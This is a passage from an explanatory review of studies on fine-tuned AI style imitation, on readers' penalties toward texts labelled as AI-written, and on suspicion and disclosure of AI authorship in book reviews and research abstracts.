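But that can't be the whole explanation, because general readers liked GPT-4o's passages even more after fine-tuning, when the model imitated difficult literary styles more closely. At least some of what fine-tuning improved must have appealed to both groups.

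### What fine-tuning removes

Two machine-written versions of one scene, in the style of the American novelist Tony Tulathimutte, illustrate the change. In the scene, a character comes out as gay in an email to everyone he knows, expects a catastrophe and receives mild approval. The prompted GPT-4o version describes the following weeks as stretching out "like an overcooked spaghetti noodle", and it ends with an explanation that his story had no villain and no fight. All three trained judges preferred the human passage, and two singled out the spaghetti simile. The fine-tuned version describes the replies as amounting to "a turbocharged Like button". All three judges preferred it to the human passage, and two praised its narrative voice.

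Chakrabarty and colleagues think that fine-tuning works by removing clichés and other marks of default model prose. This is plausible, since those habits come largely from training on what raters like, and fine-tuning gives the model a different target to match. Results from the detector Pangram give some support. It flagged 97% of the prompted passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. But the 3% is one passage out of 30, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 17%. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 91% of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones.

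The researchers measured clichés by having a Claude model list the worn-out phrases in each passage, and two of the researchers independently checked the list. They kept only the phrases both accepted, then divided the number of words in those phrases by the length of the passage. This cliché density correlated with Pangram's score at 0.60.

They then ran a mediation analysis, the method Wu and colleagues used to break down the extra engagement on LinkedIn. In the prompted condition, passages with higher detector scores were less popular among trained writers. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of that association, and three features of style together accounted for 25.4%. After fine-tuning, cliché density accounted for 1.3%, which was indistinguishable from zero.

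The abstract goes further and presents this as the reason for the reversal, which the analysis can't establish. Most of the association remains unexplained even in the prompted condition. Pangram's scores were also almost always close to 0 for human passages and close to 1 for prompted ones, so saying that trained writers disliked high-scoring passages is nearly the same as saying that they preferred human ones. After fine-tuning, almost every passage scored low, which left very few high scores to analyze. The estimated probability that trained writers would choose a fine-tuned passage with a score of 0.9 is 68%, with an interval from 37 to 89%.

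Fine-tuning changed vocabulary, rhythm, humour and point of view as well as the clichés. A more direct test would have an editor replace only the clichés in the prompted passages, then show both versions to new trained readers. If the edited passages did nearly as well as the fine-tuned ones, clichés would be the main cause.

### One model with thirty styles

The experiment shows that language models' uniform prose results from how companies usually train them and how people usually use them. After further training, GPT-4o produced passages that readers usually found closer to a particular author's style than trained writers' imitations. The training cost between $22 and $273 per author, and the model did about as well for authors with few books as for those with many.

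Instructions alone were much less effective, even though they included a description of the style and 20 sample excerpts, far more detail than most people would write. Pangram still nearly always recognised the resulting passages as AI-written. Asking a chatbot to "make it sound like me" would probably work even less well. The models date from 2024, however, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

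The fine-tuned model failed to imitate the style of one of the 30 authors, Tulathimutte. With trained and general readers pooled, it won only 18% of choices on style for him, although it won 56% on quality. For the other 29 authors, it won on style with between 51% of choices (Annie Ernaux) and 99% (Roxane Gay). Dhillon suggests that Tulathimutte's two books gave the model too little to learn from, and that his internet slang, offensive humour and sudden changes of tone are hard to copy. The first explanation fits poorly with the study's finding that the amount of training text made no detectable difference. The study also used only one machine passage per author, so the model may have happened to produce a poor imitation.

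Whether fine-tuning would keep online writing varied depends on who uses which model. A thousand people's texts could remain quite different if each person used a model trained on their own writing, but would converge on Sally Rooney's style if everyone used a model trained on her novels. A reader who judged those texts one at a time might still be delighted with each. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured preference and closeness to a style, but did not test whether the fine-tuned passages, taken together, were as varied as the human ones.

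### How the writers explained and revised their choices

A few weeks after the judging, 21 of the 28 writers gave hour-long interviews for the follow-up paper. Beforehand, each received up to 15 pairs with the authorship revealed. In ten, a judge had preferred a machine's passage to the writer's own, and in the other five the writer had preferred a machine's passage to another person's. Showing only pairs that the machine had won probably made it look stronger than it had been overall, especially in the prompted condition.

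Some writers questioned the standards they had used. One said they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and worried that they had picked the easier passage over the more distinctive one. Others stood by their judgement but explained the result by how the model worked. One reasoned that it had absorbed an enormous amount of an author's prose and so could reproduce the patterns that readers praised. Another pointed out that a model produces polished text at the first attempt, without the revision a person needs.

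Many of the writers were upset. One felt "pretty horrified" at having failed to recognise the AI's writing, and another, who had imitated Roxane Gay, began to doubt their grasp of language. A writer who had thought that AI could only recycle clichés now said it wrote competently, at least line by line, could be funny and understood irony. One planned to run all their students' work through AI checkers. These would probably catch ordinary chatbot prose but, on this study's evidence, would miss most text from fine-tuned models.

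Several writers responded that the value of writing lies outside the finished text. One called writing "a way of seeing or a way of thinking", which a person loses by handing the work to a machine. This may be a good reason to write without AI, but it doesn't help a reader decide which of two passages is better. People might also give this kind of reason after an unwelcome result. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report themes and quotations from the interviews. They don't count how many writers withdrew their original choices, and they didn't ask the writers to judge new pairs, so the interviews can't show whether the writers' taste changed.

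One writer saw little difference between AI's homogenising voice and the pressure towards sameness in American MFA programmes. Another said that students arrive having read the same books and learn to write in a very specific way. If they are right, the trained writers may have agreed so much partly because they had a similar education, and a panel of experienced novelists or editors from other countries might have judged differently.

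### Short passages in borrowed styles

Like the earlier blind tests, this one used passages too short to need a coherent plot, and both people and models worked from summaries, so they didn't have to invent a story. Dhillon expects that in longer work, models will imitate an author's voice more easily than they will keep a whole book coherent, and thinks the most realistic method is for a writer to direct the model and edit its output scene by scene. The experiment didn't test that method.

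The human writers were also at a disadvantage. Novelists rarely imitate other novelists professionally, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that MFA writers may not be especially good at it. The writers received 20 excerpts, while the fine-tuned models trained on each author's complete works, on average 583 times as much text as a prompt contained. The writers could choose whom to imitate and may have known the books well, but few are likely to have studied them that thoroughly.

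The researchers also did not compare the models' passages with the original authors' own writing, because readers might have recognised the originals or found them online. A win for the Han Kang model means that readers preferred its passage to imitations by young American writers. We don't know how it would compare with Han Kang's own prose.

Every style in the study was also one that a person had already invented. A model can imitate Lydia Davis's very short stories or Junot Díaz's mixture of Spanish and English slang because Davis and Díaz wrote the books first. Many human writers also imitate authors they admire before they develop a voice of their own. To find out whether models can develop their own voice too, researchers would have to ask both models and writers for an original voice, and have readers who know a lot of fiction judge how new it is as well as how good.

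## Labels and suspicion: what happens when readers think a machine wrote it

Outside experiments, readers usually have some idea who wrote the text they are judging. A byline, a disclosure notice or a familiar stock phrase can shape their opinion. To measure this label effect, researchers show everyone the same text and change only what they say about its author.

### Sixteen experiments with the same texts

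Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, report the largest set of such tests. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, counts 16 experiments and 27,491 participants. In nearly all of them, people read a poem or short story by ChatGPT. The researchers told some readers that an AI had written it and, in most cases, told the others that "a participant in a prior study" had written it.

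Labeling creative writing as AI-generated lowered its ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. On a seven-point scale, that would lower a rating of 5 to about 4.7. In the first experiment, which used poems, the label lowered ratings by 0.14 to 0.18 standard deviations. At that size, a random reader who saw the human label would give a higher rating than a random reader who saw the AI label about 54 or 55% of the time.

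An anonymous participant has no literary reputation, so the gap probably reflects a lower opinion of machines more than admiration for the supposed human author. In the last experiment, 1,572 people read stories that had won a *Writer's Digest* competition between 2018 and 2022. The AI label lowered the stories' appeal by 0.39 points, so weak writing doesn't explain the gap either.

### Attempts to remove the penalty

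The paper's *Online Appendix* describes a long search for conditions that would shrink the penalty.

| What the researchers varied | Effect on the penalty |
|---|---|
| First or third person | Weak signs of a larger penalty in the first person, mainly for enjoyment |
| Human, animal, alien or robot characters | Smaller for aliens in one experiment, but not in the next |
| Asking readers to judge artistry or objective quality | No significant change |
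| An article about AI's emotional or cognitive abilities | No significant change |
| A name and human traits for the AI | Larger in one experiment, no significant change in four others |
| Describing the text as a person's work with AI | About as large as for AI alone |

The initial results for aliens and for a humanised AI did not hold up when the researchers repeated the experiments. With so many tests, a few will reach significance by chance, so the repeats are a strength of the project.

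But these experiments could easily have missed a remedy that partly worked. To find one, researchers must compare two penalties, which takes more data than detecting a single penalty. Several of the experiments had about 900 people. With that many people in four equal groups, the standard error is about 0.09 standard deviations for one penalty and about 0.13 for the difference between two. A remedy that halved a penalty of 0.2 would produce a difference of 0.1, which is smaller than that standard error.

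The result for collaboration between people and AI is firmer. Readers rated the prize-winning stories 0.393 points lower when they thought an AI had written them and 0.390 points lower when they thought a person had written them with AI help. Readers of fiction may therefore give a writer little credit for using AI only as an assistant.

Raj and colleagues think the label works by making a text seem less authentic. In every experiment that measured perceived authenticity, the penalty disappeared once they held authenticity constant. But the label also lowered most of the other ratings they collected, such as how much effort or emotion seemed to have gone into the text. Readers who like a story less may rate it lower on everything, so low authenticity ratings could be a result of the penalty as well as its cause.

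### People and language models as judges

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, compared how authorship labels affect the judgments of people and language models. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of these from the English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the plain version of the story in each style. 556 people and 13 models chose which of the two versions better matched the intended style. Some judges saw no labels, some saw correct labels and others saw swapped labels.

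| Share choosing GPT-4's version | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Difference between the two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

Swapping the human and AI labels changed about one in seven of people's choices and about one in three of the models'. Adding correct labels to unlabelled texts shifted people's choices by 7.5 points, enough to turn a slight preference for GPT-4 into an even split.

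The human label named Queneau and his translator, so some of the shift among people may reflect respect for a famous author. With plainer labels, "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", the models showed much the same bias, but Haverals and Martin did not test those labels on people.

One exercise forbids the letter "e", but GPT-4's version used it nine times. Models chose that version 29% of the time when it was correctly labeled and 64% of the time when it was labeled as a person's work. One model praised it for leaving out the letter. People chose it 39% of the time under the correct label and 18% under the false one, although only about 30 people judged the exercise under each label. The label overrode this easily checked rule more often for the models than for people.

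This bias could affect writers if websites or employers use models to rank texts, though the models in the study date from spring 2025 or earlier. In a different task, *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that AI reviewers of research papers did not penalise authors for disclosing AI assistance, but all of them penalised papers whose authors said AI had done all the work. The human readers of prize-winning stories did not make this distinction.

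### Why one fiction study found no penalty

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable label effect in an experiment whose hypotheses and analysis they had preregistered. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two stories of about 200 words and showed each participant one, with a human label, an AI label or no author line. 254 readers remained after they excluded those who misremembered the label or failed a question about the story.

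The average rating out of 7 was 4.72 with the human label and 4.52 with the AI label. Based on the reported spread of ratings, the 95% interval for this 0.20-point gap is about −0.24 to 0.64. A 6.2% penalty would be 0.29 points, well inside that interval. The study's result is therefore consistent with the 16 experiments, and its estimated gap is in the same direction.

Only about 80 readers saw each label. The researchers would have needed about 800 per label to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size. They say that the sample was too small to detect effects like those they observed. The unlabelled stories scored lowest, at 4.37, which is a reason to give little weight to the order of the averages.

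The label changed how much work readers thought had gone into a story. They typically estimated that a story took 148 minutes to write if it was labelled as human-written and 6 minutes if it was labelled as AI-written. Readers who thought a story took more work also enjoyed it more, but they may have assumed it took longer to write because they enjoyed it.

Small samples can't explain every null result. In *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), an early version of the main project, 1,383 people read fictional or factual accounts of subjects such as the moon landing and the *Mona Lisa*. The label had no significant effect on any rating, and the data make an enjoyment penalty of more than about 0.1 standard deviations unlikely. The researchers later left this experiment out of their combined analysis because it included non-fiction, though they say including it gives similar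 results.

At the time they suspected that readers objected to machine authorship only when a text expressed personal feeling, as the poems did. Their later experiments give this idea little support. Differences in the penalty between poems and prose were weak and inconsistent, and most of the later prose experiments found a penalty. Genre may still matter outside fiction, where readers want information and may care less about the author's experience.

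### Ratings, money and time

People might also say they dislike AI writing without acting on that dislike. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested this with 654 Americans. Everyone read a short biography of the author Jason Brown and then the first part of a story that GPT-4 had written in his style. Half learned that ChatGPT had written it, while the rest were left to assume that Brown had.

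The researchers stopped the story partway through and asked readers how much they would give to finish it, up to 50 cents of their bonus or six minutes of copying out text. They then drew a random amount, and anyone who had offered at least that much gave the amount drawn and read the ending. Readers do best by stating their true limit, because a lower offer may lose them an ending they wanted and a higher one may make them give up more than it is worth to them.

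Readers who were told that ChatGPT wrote the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower. But they offered almost the same amount of money (a difference of 0.2 cents) and work, and spent about as long reading. Among the 37% who said they would pay more for human writing, the ratings gap was about half a standard deviation, but the label made no significant difference to what they offered.

The lower ratings would predict only a small drop in willingness to pay, so the results don't clearly show a split between what readers said and what they did. Across all readers, a story rating one standard deviation higher went with an extra 4.8 cents in willingness to pay. A drop of 0.28 standard deviations should therefore reduce it by about 1.3 cents (0.28 × 4.8). Judging by the reported p-value, the estimated effect on willingness to pay has a margin of error of about 2.2 cents either way. The experiment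 rules out a large loss, but not the small one that the lower ratings would predict.

Abel and Johnson also point out that their readers were already halfway through the story. Someone who wants to know how it ends may pay despite the label, but never open another story marked as AI. Raj and colleagues offered 864 people another text if they gave up a ten-cent bonus, and the label made no significant difference. But the plain AI label did not significantly lower the story's appeal, so the experiment can't show that ratings and behaviour diverge.

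### Liking a text and trusting its writer

Readers can enjoy a text and still think less of the person who produced it. McGuire's *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation* describes three experiments and a field survey that compared people who worked with AI and people who worked with another person. Ratings of the work did not reliably differ, but others rated the people who had used AI worse and thought they had put in less effort.

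Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, studied trust in 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. People trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. The researchers attribute this to reduced legitimacy, roughly the sense that a person is doing the job in a proper and accepted way. Rewording the disclosure or making it mandatory did not prevent the loss of trust. The loss was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate.

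A follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, divides legitimacy into the impressions that a person works in a typical way, is committed to the task and is authentic. If the first matters much, the penalty may shrink as AI use becomes ordinary, though a writer who uses AI can still seem uncommitted.

Disclosing AI use reduces trust, but Schilke and Reimann found that being exposed by someone else reduces it more. Suppose a writer would lose 2 points of trust by disclosing and 3 by being found out. If q is the chance of exposure, a writer who stays silent loses 3 × q points on average, which is less than 2 whenever q is below two-thirds. A writer who thinks only about reputation therefore has a reason to stay silent unless exposure is quite likely.

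Readers would prefer to know when a writer has used AI. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave 727 people descriptions of different ways to use AI. Those who imagined themselves as readers thought disclosure more necessary than those who imagined themselves as writers. When the writer let the AI take the lead, people in the reader role were more likely to want disclosure, while those in the writer role were less likely to think it necessary.

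### When disclosure does no harm

Specialists reading research abstracts reacted differently from readers of fiction. In *LLM or Human?*, 69 people trained in machine learning or related subjects judged abstracts written by researchers, written by a model from the full paper, or rewritten by a model from the researchers' version. Half of the participants knew which kind they were reading, and the others had to guess.

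| Average trust, from −2 to 2 | Source hidden | Source disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own abstract | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Rewritten by a model | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by a model | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The paper concludes that openness itself increases trust, even in fully machine-written abstracts. But its tests compare each average with zero, not with the average in the other column. Trust in model-written abstracts hardly changed, although only the second figure was significantly above zero. The increases for the other two kinds are larger, but the paper doesn't report whether they could be due to chance.

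When participants saw all three versions of an abstract together, 55% of those who knew the sources chose the rewritten one. When the sources were hidden, no version had a significant lead. Knowing that a model had edited a researcher's text doesn't seem to have put these readers off, and may have attracted them. All of them had used language models, and abstracts are mainly meant to report findings clearly. They also rated the text and the research, whereas Schilke and Reimann measured trust in the person who had used AI.

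### Suspicion in book reviews

Most machine-written text online carries no label, so readers rely on clues. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, looked for suspicion in 863 one- to three-star Amazon reviews of bestsellers in eight categories. GPT-5.2 scored how strongly each review suggested that AI had written the book, and flagged 38 of them (4.4%).

Books on generative AI accounted for a third of the flagged reviews, and 35.1% of the reviews in that category (13 of 37) were flagged. The next highest rate was 5.7%, for gardening books, and the lowest was 0.8%, for American history. Dibia collected mainly the critical reviews that other customers had found most helpful, so the figures describe visible criticism and not the opinions of readers in general.

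Two of the 38 reviews turned out not to mention AI authorship. The other 36 gave these main reasons:

| Main reason for suspicion | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Prose style, such as em dashes or repetitive structure | 8 |
| No reason given | 7 |
| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
| Poor writing or editing | 4 |
| Visible AI output, such as generated pictures | 4 |
| An author who seems not to exist | 3 |
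| Factual errors | 2 |
| Unlike the author's other books | 1 |

Only seven reviews relied mainly on evidence beyond the quality of the writing, either visible AI output or a doubtful author. Such evidence explains half of the suspicion about gardening books. One reader of a colouring book, for example, noticed a little figure that seemed to have leaves growing out of its head.

Elsewhere, reviewers often used "AI-generated" as another way of calling a book empty. Among reviews with strong complaints about shallow content, 13.0% of those for books about AI also blamed AI, compared with 4.4% of those for non-technical books. The subject may lead readers to suspect AI, but books about AI may also be more likely to contain machine-written text. Dibia couldn't separate the two explanations without knowing how each book was written.

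Suspicion had no visible effect on sales rank. Books with at least one flagged review had a median position of 5.5 on their bestseller lists, while the others had a median of 7. The most frequently accused book, *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, averaged 4.1 stars even though reviewers suspected AI in half of its low-star reviews in the sample. But every book in the study was a bestseller, so the sample excludes any books that suspicion kept off the lists.

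### False accusations

At least two of the 36 accusations were wrong. Reviewers in 2024 and 2025 blamed AI for books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. The true number could be higher, because accusations against newer books are much harder to disprove.

The study of research abstracts better shows how often readers' suspicions are wrong, because the researchers knew the source of every text. Participants who had to guess were right in 35 of 98 cases, or 36%, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They suspected a model's involvement in 18 of the 32 abstracts that people had written without one. They thought 20 of the 33 abstracts that a model had written in full were purely human work.

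The readers did about as well as if they had guessed at random. They suspected some use of a model in 53 abstracts, but 34% of those were written entirely by humans, about the same proportion as in the whole set (33%). However, these texts were short and formulaic. Dibia cites earlier research in which people who used language models every day for writing identified machine-written non-fiction with high accuracy.

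The clues can also contradict one another. Those experienced readers treated flawless grammar as a sign of AI, while some Amazon reviewers treated bad grammar as one. A reviewer of a security guide concluded that it was "either AI slop, poorly edited, or English is not the writer's first language". A participant in the abstract study was also unsure whether a text came from a non-native speaker or a model; a human had written it. People who write in a second language therefore risk suspicion from readers as well as from detectors. Having a model polish their English may remove the mistakes but add the stock phrases that other readers look for.

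An accusation based on style can do serious harm. *LLM or Human?* reports that the University of Minnesota expelled a PhD student in early 2025 after faculty reviewers judged that parts of his exam answers resembled ChatGPT's in style and structure. The student said he had used AI tools only to check grammar. The resemblance alone could not establish who was right. Some writers now avoid words known as markers of AI writing, which may make suspicion less likely but can't prove who wrote a text.

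### Rules about disclosure

Rules on AI use could spare readers some of this guesswork, but they vary, and readers don't always see what authors declare. Amazon has required authors who publish through its Kindle service to declare AI-generated content since September 2023, but Dibia notes that Amazon relies on their honesty and doesn't show the declaration to customers. *LLM or Human?* reports that AAAI, a large AI conference, prohibits authors from having a model generate text blindly, while the CHI and NeurIPS conferences explicitly allow models for editing. Other conferences have no rule.

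Dibia proposes that sites wanting to act on readers' suspicions wait until several reviewers independently accuse the same book and cite concrete evidence. In the Amazon data, this test would have picked out two gardening books and the two most frequently accused books on generative AI. It would have excluded the cases where a lone reviewer said ChatGPT wrote a book that was published before ChatGPT's release.
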